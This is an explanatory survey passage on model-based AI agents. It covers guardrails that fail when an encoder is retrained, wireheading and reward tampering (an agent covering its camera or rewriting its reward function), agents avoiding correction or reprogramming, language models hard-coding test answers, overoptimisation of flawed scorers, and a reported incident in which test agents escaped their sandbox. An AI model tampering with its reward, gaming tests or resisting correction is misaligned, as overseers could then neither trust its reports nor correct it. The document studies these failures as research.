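The encoder must also produce as many numbers as there are variables. When Klindt and colleagues gave an encoder fewer than eight numbers to represent eight variables, it recovered as many variables as it had numbers and did poorly on the rest. They do not yet know what determines which information it keeps.

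The variables also have to change at similar speeds. Suppose the correlation between observations is 0.99 for the brightness of a room and 0.95 for a child's position. The square of the brightness has a correlation of 0.98, so an encoder with room for only two numbers could use both for brightness and leave out the child's position. In the researchers' own tests, encoders made this kind of substitution.

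#### The robot-arm test

Klindt and colleagues tested the theory on images of a simulated arm with a shoulder joint and a wrist joint, using two kinds of training data. For the first, they drew joint angles from a Gaussian distribution and rendered the images, which required no exploration. The second came from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy moved the arm to reach targets. The table gives $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect recovery, 0 for a formula that does no better than guessing the average, and negative for one that does worse.

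| Training data | Shoulder angle from latent state | Wrist angle from latent state | Latent state from both angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian poses, $\rho=0.99$ | about 0.95 | about 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Policy, images 1 frame apart | 0.71 | −0.03 | −0.39 |
| Policy, images 8 frames apart | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Policy, images 64 frames apart | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.44 |

With images eight frames apart, the researchers could still recover each angle moderately well using the goal-directed data. But a linear formula based on the true angles explained at most half of the variation in the latent states. The policy had favoured certain wrist positions, and the two joints changed at different speeds. The researchers scored every encoder on Gaussian poses, so some of the gap may also come from those poses being rare in the goal-directed training data.

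A competent agent that learns from its own work mostly produces goal-directed data, whereas Klindt and colleagues recommend exploration that resembles a random walk. Such exploration is easy in a simulator, but a robot should not move its arms at random near people.

#### Which direction means what

Even the successful encoder's outputs were unlabelled. The researchers measured recovery by fitting a formula using joint angles they already knew. The result shows that the latent state contains the angles, but someone who didn't know any angles could not tell which direction in it represented the wrist. Unlabelled training can't identify that direction because every rotation of the latent state gets the same score, so a retrained encoder may arrive at a different rotation.

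A small rotation can disable a guardrail. Suppose the first number in a latent state, $s_1$, is the distance $d$ between the robot and the nearest person, and the second is the room's brightness $b$, both scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A fixed guardrail penalises any plan in which $s_1$ falls below −1, meaning that the robot gets unusually close to someone. Retraining then rotates the latent states by 30 degrees:

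$$s_1=0.87\,d+0.5\,b$$

If the robot gets very close to a person ($d=-1.5$) in a bright room ($b=1$), $s_1$ is about −0.8 and the guardrail adds no penalty. The new encoder has exactly the same training score as the old one.

Distance-based costs don't have this problem, because rotating two points together doesn't change the distance between them. Klindt and colleagues prove that a planner with such a cost would choose the same plan in the learned latent states as in the true variables if its world model were accurate. They add that the encoder, the world model and the cost must stay consistent with one another. That condition fails if the encoder rotates while a guardrail stays fixed.

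Engineers could repair the guardrail by running the same stored images through the old and new encoders, calculating the rotation that maps the old outputs to the new ones, and applying it to the cost. If the latent state has 192 numbers and the rotation is exact, about 192 sufficiently varied images would be enough, with no new labels. This is a simpler version of de Blanc's translation. The repair becomes unreliable if the relation between the encoders is nonlinear, as it may be for goal-directed data, and it fails if the new encoder has dropped the feature the guardrail uses.

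The repair also conflicts with LeCun's requirement that nothing may alter the intrinsic cost. To preserve the cost's meaning, some program or person must be able to rewrite its formula after each retraining. That access would need protection too, because anyone who controlled it could change the agent's objective.

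## Whether model-based agents tamper with their own reward

Even if an agent's objective is protected from outsiders, the agent itself may be able to change the objective or falsify the information that the objective uses. *Wireheading* means raising the measured reward by interfering with its measurement or computation instead of doing the task. The name comes from 1950s experiments in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains. They pressed it so persistently that they forgot to eat.

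Whether a planner would do something similar depends on what its objective scores. A cleaning robot, for example, might plan ten steps ahead using a camera and a program that rates the camera's view from 0 to 10 for cleanliness. If the robot cleans, the program rates the view 8 at every step, and the room is worth 8 to the owner. If it covers the camera with a photograph of a spotless room, the rating is 10, but the room stays dirty and is worth only 2.

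Two planners could share one world model, which predicts both the readings and the room correctly, and differ only in their objectives:

$$J_{\text{signal}}=\sum_{t=1}^{10}\hat r_t,\qquad J_{\text{room}}=\sum_{t=1}^{10}U(\hat s_t)$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reading, $\hat s_t$ is the predicted state of the room, and $U$ gives the value of that state. The first planner gives covering the camera 100 points and cleaning 80, so it covers the camera. The second gives covering the camera 20 points and cleaning 80, so it cleans. The first planner has made no mistake about the world, and a better world model would only strengthen its prediction that covering the camera earns more points.

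### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied this choice for idealised planners with unlimited computing power. They gave each agent a delusion box, a device the agent can program to replace what its sensors report.

A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as part of its observations, so it programs the box to report the highest possible reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the agent would earn $\bar r$ per step honestly, it will use the box at the latest when its estimate of the probability that the box exists passes

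$$\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The cleaning robot earns 0.8 of the maximum reward without tampering, so by this argument it would use the box once it was 83% sure the box existed.

Two other agents also use the box. One has a goal defined by its observations, and it fakes them whenever that is quicker than getting real ones. The other is rewarded for predicting its next observation, so it programs the box to output something easy to predict. Bengio's Predictor has no such incentive as long as developers follow his rule never to reward it for the effects of its answers. Only an agent that seeks to learn as much as possible about its environment avoids relying on the box, because it learns little from observations it wrote itself.

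Ring and Orseau argue that an agent that has fooled itself can still be harmful. They consider a reinforcement learning agent whose program the environment can alter. Under some simplifying conditions, the best such agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to keep its program intact, because an altered program might stop collecting the perfect reward. A robot with a covered camera would likewise have a reason to stop its owner from uncovering it. Ring and Orseau present most of these results as arguments rather than full proofs.

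### Learning what to value

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) starts from the objection that maximising expected reward is not a human goal. Dewey's alternative agent has a pool of possible utility functions, each of which assigns a value to a whole history of actions and observations. It also has a rule for updating their probabilities as evidence comes in. In simplified form, it chooses

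$$a^*=\underset{a}{\arg\max}\sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

where $h$ is a possible history and $U$ a possible utility function. No reward signal appears in the formula, but $P(U\mid h)$ depends on what happens, and the agent can influence that.

*Value learners & wireheading*, an online post about Dewey's agent, describes a drone that must deliver a sandwich to a customer's workplace or home. Suppose the two are equally likely to be right, and a correct delivery is worth 10 at work and 6 at home, where the sandwich arrives cold. Phoning the customer first is worth 8 on average. But if the updating rule accepts any text message that names the workplace, the drone can send itself such a message and expect 10.

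A rule that accounted for who sent the message would leave the odds even. Flying to the workplace would then be worth 5, and the drone would phone. Such a rule is possible because the history in Dewey's formula includes the agent's own actions, but the designers have to specify it correctly.

### Scoring the modelled world

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes that an agent first infer a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then compute utility from the state of that model. Hibbard compares this with how he thinks about his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. Their happiness matters to him, so he has a reason to avoid delusions about them.

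In his formula, the utility of a history $h$ is an average over the hidden states $z$ that the model $q$ considers possible:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

In one of his examples, an agent observes an on/off switch through a sensor. The switch keeps its position for four steps, then takes a new one at random. The agent scores a point whenever the action it took one step earlier matches the switch's current position. If it watches the switch, it is certain of the next position on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it averages 0.875 points per step. The agent can also overwrite its own sensor, but it chooses not to, because it could then no longer follow the switch and its average would fall to 0.5.

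The example depends on the agent needing fresh observations. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would place no extra value on further observation. It would have no reason to keep its sensors working, though it would also gain nothing from deluding itself. Hibbard gives examples rather than a general proof. His method also requires the designer's description of what matters to match something in the learned model, which is the ontology problem again.

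Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), adds that errors in the world model become errors in the utility function. If the cleaning robot's model wrongly predicts that pushing dirt under the carpet removes it, the planner will push dirt under the carpet. Hibbard therefore wants the agent to keep improving its model and to recompute its utility function as the model improves.

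An agent that scores states can still tamper with its reward if the score depends on the wrong part of the state. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Everitt and Hutter, gives an example in which the state describes both the world and any distortion of the agent's reward. The utility function gives the highest utility to every state in which the distortion fixes the reward at its maximum, so the agent chooses to delude itself. In the cleaning example, the same would happen if the objective scored the modelled reading instead of the modelled room.

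Many current planners are closer to this case than their design suggests. DINO-WM scores a plan by comparing a predicted latent state with a goal state, but both represent camera images. If its world model could predict the result of taping a picture of the goal over the lens, that plan would get an almost perfect score. Such a planner avoids wireheading only because it can't take that kind of action or its model can't predict the result.

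### Rewriting the function and falsifying its input

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. An agent can change its reward function, for instance by editing the code or influencing the feedback that trains it. Or it can falsify the information the function receives, as the robot does by covering its camera.

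One remedy for the first kind, which they trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to score the predicted future with the reward function the agent has now. If $\theta_t$ stands for the settings of the reward function at time $t$, the change at time $k$ is from the first of these sums to the second:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(s_t;\theta_t)\qquad\longrightarrow\qquad\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(s_t;\theta_k)$$

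An agent that maximises the first sum gains from any plan that makes its future reward function assign higher rewards. If the agent maximises the second sum, changes to its future reward function don't affect the score of a given state.

For example, in a third plan, the cleaning robot rewrites its function to return 100 every time and stops cleaning. The table gives each plan's total over ten steps.

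| Plan | Future reward signal | Present function, applied to the predicted camera image | Present function, applied to the predicted room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Cover the camera | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Rewrite the function and stop cleaning | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |

If the robot scores predicted outcomes with its current reward function, it gains nothing by rewriting that function, because the current one gives a dirty room only 2 points a step. But if the function takes a camera image as input, covering the camera still scores highest. The robot cleans only when it applies its current function to the predicted state of the room.

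LeCun's planner already evaluates predicted states with its present cost, which protects the cost from the agent's plans. This does not prevent the danger LeCun warned about, in which training itself adjusts the cost, because training can do so without the planner comparing that change with other plans.

#### When the agent guards its objective

An agent that judges the future by its present objective may have an incentive to keep that objective, even if the objective is wrong. Everitt and colleagues show this in a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also change the reward function by stepping on certain squares.

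| How the agent plans | What the best plan does |
|---|---|
| It maximises its future reward signal | Makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects both |
| It uses its present function and foresees that a corrected function would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| It uses its present function and plans as if that function would also guide its later actions | Doesn't avoid the user or touch the settings, and ends up collecting diamonds |

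The warehouse robot that blocked a door to avoid being reprogrammed belongs in the second row. If it had planned as if it would keep working at full speed after the reprogramming, it would have had no reason to block the door.

A basic explicit planner works in this second way without any special design. It searches over whole sequences of actions as if it would carry out every action in them, and it scores the results with its current cost function. Adding a critic can change this, because the critic can learn that low scores follow corrections as well as shutdowns.

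Everitt and colleagues mention a similar difference between two standard learning algorithms. Some versions of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may account for future changes to the objective, while Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best action next, may ignore them.

An agent that ignores future corrections when it plans may spend an hour moving rocks into the goal area and then, after the correction, another hour moving them out. It also won't protect its reward function from accidents, and it has no incentive to keep the means of correction working. The result covers changes to the reward function but not the off switch. If a robot's world model predicts that its arm will stop moving when the power is off, the robot can still expect to lose reward by being switched off.

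The result also requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. If people or other machines could read the function, the agent might rewrite it to persuade them that it intended to cooperate.

#### Guarding the world model

Hibbard proposes applying the reward function to the agent's beliefs. This addresses false inputs, but the reward function must then stay matched to how the model represents those beliefs. If the model starts to represent the same beliefs with different numbers, a fixed reward function may encourage the wrong behaviour. A guardrail cost can fail in the same way after engineers retrain the encoder.

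An agent that foresaw this might resist retraining of its world model, just as the agent in the grid avoided the user. Engineers could remove the motive by updating the reward function to match each new model, or by having the agent plan as if its model would not change. Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under their assumptions, an agent would have no incentive for either kind of tampering if its rewards were based on its beliefs and it planned using its present reward function, ignoring future changes. The reward function would still have to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly and reward the right thing.

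#### Learning from corrections without controlling them

Another approach treats corrections as evidence about what people want. The agent's objective is the intended reward function, which it doesn't know and estimates from what people tell it. In a 2026 slide presentation, de Font Reaulx defends the similar idea that reward signals are observations about an underlying value, not the thing to be maximised.

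In the grid, such an agent would go to the user as soon as possible if it knew the user's information was reliable. It would learn nothing by forging a correction. Like the drone with the good updating rule, it relies on designers to specify how people's statements relate to what they want. The agent can't check this specification against data because it never observes the intended reward, so if the designers get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction. Everitt and colleagues also warn that an agent eager for information might interrogate people forcefully.

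One variant avoids part of this problem by having the agent pursue the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. In the grid, that policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would have chosen diamonds, and then collects diamonds. The agent would gain nothing by manipulating the actual user, but it might also ignore a real correction that people would not have made under the harmless policy.

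### Is reward what agents optimise?

These analyses define the agent as one that maximises reward. Turner, who developed the power-seeking theorems, thinks this describes few trained systems. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. If a person rewards a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's habits of recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later learn that the button exists, but nothing has trained it to want the button pressed.

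A robot that cared about clearing rubbish might avoid pressing its own reward button if it predicted that doing so would make it care about buttons instead and leave the rubbish where it was. Selecting agents by their reward doesn't show that they seek reward, because the same selection favours agents that seek anything that always accompanied reward in training, such as a cleared floor.

Turner's argument is mainly about methods that train a policy directly from reward, without a world model. He accepts that AIXI, the idealised planner on which Ring and Orseau based their agents, would seize control of its reward. Critics reply that this exception covers the agents that matter most, since capable agents will plan.

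The two sides disagree about AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines a learned network with a search. Critics point out that as the search gets longer, it corrects the network's errors and converges on the moves that earn the most reward. A long enough search will reveal that capturing a piece would lose the game, however highly the network rates captures. They regard the network as a store of earlier search results. Turner answers that most of the program's skill comes from the network, which may value things that merely accompanied reward in the past. He suspects the outcome depends on how much of an agent's computation is search at run time.

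The critics are right that a planner optimises its objective much more directly than a learned policy does. But AlphaZero searches with the exact rules of the game, which determine who has won, whereas a robot planner has to use a reward predictor trained on recordings. If no camera was ever covered in those recordings, nobody can know in advance whether the predictor will give a covered camera a high or low score. The planner optimises the predictor's output, which may correspond to a clean room, a high reading or something else.

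### The argument that advanced agents would test their reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would interfere with how its reward is provided, with bad results. The argument concerns an agent that plans in an unknown environment and learns its goal from rewards. The rewards are meant to indicate that something about the world is satisfactory, but the agent may conclude that the sending of the reward is itself what was satisfactory, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

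The cleaning robot would have two hypotheses, one that clean rooms earn reward and one that high readings do. Both fit all its experience. It could test them by covering the camera for one step. If only clean rooms count, it loses 6 points and goes back to cleaning. If readings count, it gains 2 points on that step and every later one. Over ten steps, the test is worthwhile if the robot gives the second hypothesis a probability above about 23%. Over 1,000 steps, 0.3% is enough. Because the reward does come from the reading, the test will support the second hypothesis.

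After that, anyone who might uncover the camera threatens the robot's future reward. Cohen and Hutter conclude in The Decoder that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind.

The argument depends on several assumptions. The agent has to think of the second hypothesis, and training must not have made it far less plausible than the first. The agent must give up little by running a test, compared with what it could gain. It also needs actions that can reach the source of its reward. A program with internet access may have such actions, but one confined to a few permitted moves may not. The agent also has to be able to outwit people who try to stop it.

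Turner's objection applies most strongly to the assumption about plausibility. If training builds concepts of rubbish and floors long before the agent knows anything about its reward signal, the agent may give the second hypothesis very little weight. Given the numbers above, even that may be enough to make the test worthwhile over a long enough future. But this reply works only if the agent already treats its goal as something unknown that it has to learn from rewards. An agent that simply cared about clean floors would have no reason to run the test.

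The argument also doesn't apply directly to a planner with a written objective, or to one with a reward predictor that engineers trained and froze before deployment. ReQueST can work the second way, with people labelling imagined events before the agent starts work. No later reward can then confirm the harmful hypothesis. However, people who label video clips may teach the predictor that a room only needs to look clean.

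Cohen and colleagues discuss five other ways to avoid the problem: short planning horizons, imitation of people, quantilisers, risk aversion, and inferring people's goals from their behaviour. They have concerns about each. As the ten-step calculation shows, a short horizon helps because it leaves the robot less time to benefit from a successful test, but it would also stop the robot from planning long jobs.

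### Evidence from trained systems

The experimental evidence comes mainly from language models. In 2024, Anthropic trained versions of its model Claude on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat, then gave them a chance to rewrite the code that computed their reward. The models rewrote it in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner takes the low rate as support for his view. The cases of tampering are also evidence that a model can generalize from cheating on other tasks to changing its own reward function without being trained to do so.

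Models released in 2025 more often cheated without tampering. When asked to write a program that passed a set of tests, some wrote the expected answers into the program. This exploits a poor measure of success but leaves the tests and the reward function intact. The motive is also hard to establish. A model that writes about getting a higher reward may want reward for its own sake, or may be using the word loosely to mean doing the task well.

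Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, because language models already have information about reward when reinforcement learning begins. Training can therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a system that reliably gives up the task for the reward signal. Under his proposed test, a system is reward-seeking if it tampers with the signal and chooses reward over the task in more than 70% of clear choices between them, across varied tasks.

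None of these models planned with a separate learned world model, so their behaviour is weak evidence about the planners the theory covers. A direct test would pair the same world model with each of the two objectives from the cleaning example and see which planner covered the camera. The training data would need to include some covered cameras, since a planner can't choose to tamper if its world model has never learned what tampering does. Everitt and colleagues want experiments in settings where tampering is possible, and point to REALab, a framework for studying such behaviour.

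## Whether explicit search exploits flawed objectives more than learned policies do

Even without tampering with its sensors or code, a planner can earn a high score without doing the task, by finding a plan whose score is too high because of an error in its objective or world model. With enough optimisation, this becomes *overoptimisation*, in which the measured score keeps rising while the true result gets worse. A learned policy trained to maximise the same score can overoptimise too, so the question is whether searching at run time makes the problem worse.

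### How a larger search selects for errors

The optimiser's curse grows with $N$, the number of plans a planner compares. In the table, scoring errors again follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The second column gives the average error in the winning score when all the plans are equally good. The third gives the same average when the plans' true values also vary, with the same standard deviation as the errors.

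| Plans compared | Error in the winning score, equally good plans | Error in the winning score, varied plans | True gain over an average plan, varied plans | Chance of including a one-in-100,000 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 | over 99.9% |

The errors in the second column grow slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ when $N$ is large. They also make most searches look worse than they are. If all the plans are equally good, choosing an overrated one does no harm. If their true values vary as much as the errors do, half of the winner's lead is real, so a longer search still finds better plans. Similar plans also tend to share errors. A million arm movements that differ by a millimetre may contain only a few hundred independent errors, which would make the winner less overrated.

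But bell curves leave out the rare, hugely overrated plans that make a large search dangerous. If one plan in 100,000 is harmful and scores 20 points too high, a search of a million plans will almost certainly find one and choose it, because no ordinary error comes close to 20 points. So as the search grew, the true result would improve at first and then get much worse.

The table also assumes that the planner samples at random. The cross-entropy method samples in rounds, using the best results of each round to guide the next, so it can move towards an error that the same number of random samples would have missed.

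### Plans that work only in the world model

Errors in the world model have the same effect as errors in the objective. The table-clearing robot that underestimated how many dishes would break compared only three plans. If it compared thousands of ways to sweep, at different speeds and angles, it would tend to choose the one whose breakages the model underestimated most.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measures how often a planner finds a working plan and then replaces it with one that only looks better. The title compares such plans to adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause a network to make mistakes, such as a slightly altered photograph of a panda that a classifier labels as a gibbon. The study ran two sampling planners, including the cross-entropy method, on published latent world models. In one comparison, the final plan failed on 7% to 52% of the problems that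 the planner had solved at some stage of its search. Limiting the size of the actions prevented some of these failures but not all, and the bad plans could not be identified using the world models alone.

Some of these failures may be due to chance. A planner that produces a plan at every stage has many chances to find one that works, so an earlier plan will sometimes succeed where the last one fails, even if the search isn't exploiting anything. The study cites an experiment by Boney and colleagues that is harder to attribute to chance. As their planner kept optimizing its plan, the true reward fell while the predicted reward stayed high.

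The type of search also matters. Researchers have called the cross-entropy method comparatively robust to model errors, which may help explain why it did better than gradient descent in DINO-WM. Gradient descent follows the model's gradients even when they lead towards a mistake.

Hierarchical planning gives the search more models to exploit, and LeCun's example of planning a trip to Paris would need several levels. *CriticJEPA* (2026) cites a two-level version of LeWorldModel in which the search exploited errors in the higher-level model. CriticJEPA improved control without retraining the world model, by changing how the agent generates and judges plans. It uses the model mainly to evaluate proposed plans and limits extra computation to short corrections. Boney and colleagues instead penalised plans that looked unlike the training data. Both methods restrict the search, so they may also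 rule out good but unusual plans.

Learned policies can exploit such flaws too. A Dreamer agent trains its policy on experience simulated by its world model, so training can exploit the model's errors and store the result in the policy's weights. Training a policy to copy experts does not encourage this, because it rewards matching the experts rather than scoring well. Exploitation may therefore depend more on whether an agent optimises a score or imitates experts than on whether it searches at run time.

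### A wrong model that experience confirms

A world model can mislead an agent that compares only two plans, if the agent's own experience never exposes the error. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, study agents whose world model can't represent the truth, whatever values its parameters take. They borrow an idea from economics called a Berk-Nash equilibrium. In its simplest form, an action $a$ is stable if it satisfies both of these conditions:

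$$\theta^*=\underset{\theta}{\arg\min}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)\big),\qquad a\in\underset{a'}{\arg\max}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid a')}\big[u(a',y)\big]$$

$Q$ gives the true probability of each result $y$, $Q_\theta$ gives its probability under the model with parameters $\theta$, and $u$ gives its value to the agent. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The agent fits its model to the results of its own actions, and the fitted model leads it to repeat them.

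For example, suppose a robot can carry ten dishes quickly, in 40 seconds, breaking one on average, or slowly, in 60 seconds, breaking none. Its world model assumes that speed doesn't affect breakages, so after many quick trips it predicts one broken dish at either speed. If the objective penalizes each second by 1 point and each broken dish by 100, the predicted penalty is 140 for quick carrying and 160 for slow, so the robot continues to carry dishes quickly. These trips keep breaking one dish on average, which matches its prediction. Raising the penalty per dish to 10,000 would not help, because the model would still predict the same number of breakages at both speeds.

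Xu and colleagues apply this reasoning to language models. A model that can't distinguish a user's approval from being correct may keep agreeing with users who are wrong. The theory predicts that this behaviour will either stabilise or alternate between good and bad, depending on the rewards. They report that tests on six families of language models matched these predictions. They conclude that safety depends more on what an agent is able to believe than on the size of its rewards.

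That conclusion is broader than the evidence, because tests of behaviour can't show that a language model contains a mistaken world model and optimises against it. The argument applies to learned policies as well as planners. An explicit planner has the advantage that engineers who discovered the robot's mistake could replace its world model with one that takes speed into account, without changing the objective or the search.

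### Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning

The best-known comparison of run-time search with a learned policy is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which optimises a language model's answers against the same flawed scorer in two ways. In best-of-$n$ selection, the model writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest score is kept. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model's weights until its answers score well, and it then writes a single answer.

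The scorer was a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters instead. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised the small models' scores and measured how the gold score changed.

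They measured how far each method had moved from the original language model by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the new answers and the old ones. If $R$ is the gain in gold score, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha_1-\beta_1 d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_2-\beta_2\log d)$$

The $\alpha$ terms describe the early improvement and the $\beta$ terms the later damage. Both curves rise and then fall. Best-of-$n$ loses all its gain at twice the distance of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times.

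These distances don't translate simply into effort. The divergence for best-of-$n$ is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which grows very slowly with $n$. If the gold score peaked at 1,000 answers, the curve implies that losing the whole gain would take about 50 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve from results with up to 1,000 answers, and its predictions held up to 60,000, the most they tested. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the original model for the same improvement. Some of this movement affects neither score, so they warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

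Reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ looked much more alike when compared at equal scores from the small reward model. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in that model's score to achieve the same gain in the true (gold) score, but it then reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-$n$ did. These results do not support the claim that selection at run time exploits a flawed scorer more than a trained policy does.

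#### Which errors caused the fall

Gao and colleagues prove that the gold score would always rise with the measured score if true quality and the scorer's errors were independent and each followed a bell curve. This is the situation in the table's columns for varied plans. Since the gold score fell, some errors must have been of a more dangerous kind. They think the main cause was that optimisation produced answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after the extra words stop helping.

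Making the reward model larger or training it on more data reduced the damage. A language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the reward model no more than one with 1.2 billion, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend. None of these language models could deliberately manipulate its reward model, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

Gathering fresh human judgements during training should also help. If engineers retrain the reward model at $k$ evenly spaced points and the coefficients stay the same, the fitted curve implies an extra gain of $\beta_2 d\log k$. A planner that never updates its objective would not get this gain.

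#### Why the test is indirect

Best-of-$n$ is a very limited form of search. Every candidate comes from a language model trained on human writing, so the model might have given the winning answer anyway. In this respect it resembles the quantiliser, which also starts from ordinary plans. A robot planner can try sequences of movements that no person would make, and refine them over many rounds. The experiment also had no world model whose errors a search could exploit, and no actions whose effects built up over time. A more powerful search might have done worse than reinforcement learning, but the curves don't show whether it would.

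### How much search a scorer can support

A scorer trained on more data should withstand a longer search. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) measured how much longer, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used these to select the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

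Their theory treats the true quality of each answer as an independent draw from a bell curve. It puts a ceiling on the true gain $\Delta$:

$$\Delta\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality, $K$ is the KL divergence that the optimiser may use, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 1%, the gain can't exceed 2.3 standard deviations with 600 comparisons, or 4.2 with 300,000, however long the search continues. The square root of a logarithm appears both here and in the growth of the winner's error because each describes the largest of many random draws.

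In the experiments, the highest true reward grew with the square root of $\log M$, as the theory predicts. This held even when about a third of the training labels were wrong, though the fit was slightly looser. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the pattern of rapidly diminishing returns. The theory also assumes that judging one answer reveals nothing about similar ones, which is too pessimistic for a network that generalises.

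The formula suggests that the number of candidates worth comparing grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons in the training data. Searching beyond that number can waste computation or make the true result worse. A designer who gave a planner 1,000 times more computing power without improving its objective could easily exceed it.

Aouad and colleagues also tried an idealised form of reinforcement learning, which gives more weight to answers with higher scores instead of picking only the top one. The pattern was similar, but they didn't train a policy, so this doesn't show how a real one would behave. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always the best choice for best-of-$n$, yet can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. This is because best-of-$n$ depends only on the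 order of the scores, while training also depends on how far apart they are. A planner might therefore benefit more than a learned policy from a more accurate reward model.

No real scorer ranks everything correctly, however, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the field, warns that a larger $n$ may make the scorer's mistakes easier to find. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe, while one that acts simply or randomly will be safe. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount would avoid the catastrophe and still produce valuable results. This result fits the planners that kept searching after they had found a working plan. But it also applies to learned policies, which can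 become very capable at pursuing a fixed objective too.

### Planning inside learned policies

A network with no built-in planner may also search. The clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) studied a Sokoban agent trained by trial and error without a world model. Simple probes on the agent's internal activations predicted which way it would move and push boxes several steps later. When the researchers altered those activations, the agent changed its route to match. It also solved more puzzles when given extra time to compute before moving, as an agent that searches would.

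Chess networks can also look ahead without an explicit search. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, a program that normally combines a network with search, and ran the network alone. In positions with one clear best line of play, a probe on the network's activations could identify the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Language models can look ahead too. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, it often chose a rhyme before starting the second line. In one poem the planned word was "rabbit", and when the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

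These studies weaken the assumption that only explicit planners select among possible futures. They also support Hubinger and colleagues' expectation that training can produce networks that search, at least in puzzles and games. But looking ahead to one move or one rhyme involves much less search than comparing thousands of plans, and a network can do only a limited amount of computation before each action. The studies did not test whether longer internal planning finds more errors in an objective. To measure this, researchers would first need to know what the network uses to score its options.

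### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were language models without a separate world model, a written cost function or a program that searched over and scored plans. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks and notes that the agents were running with reduced safeguards.

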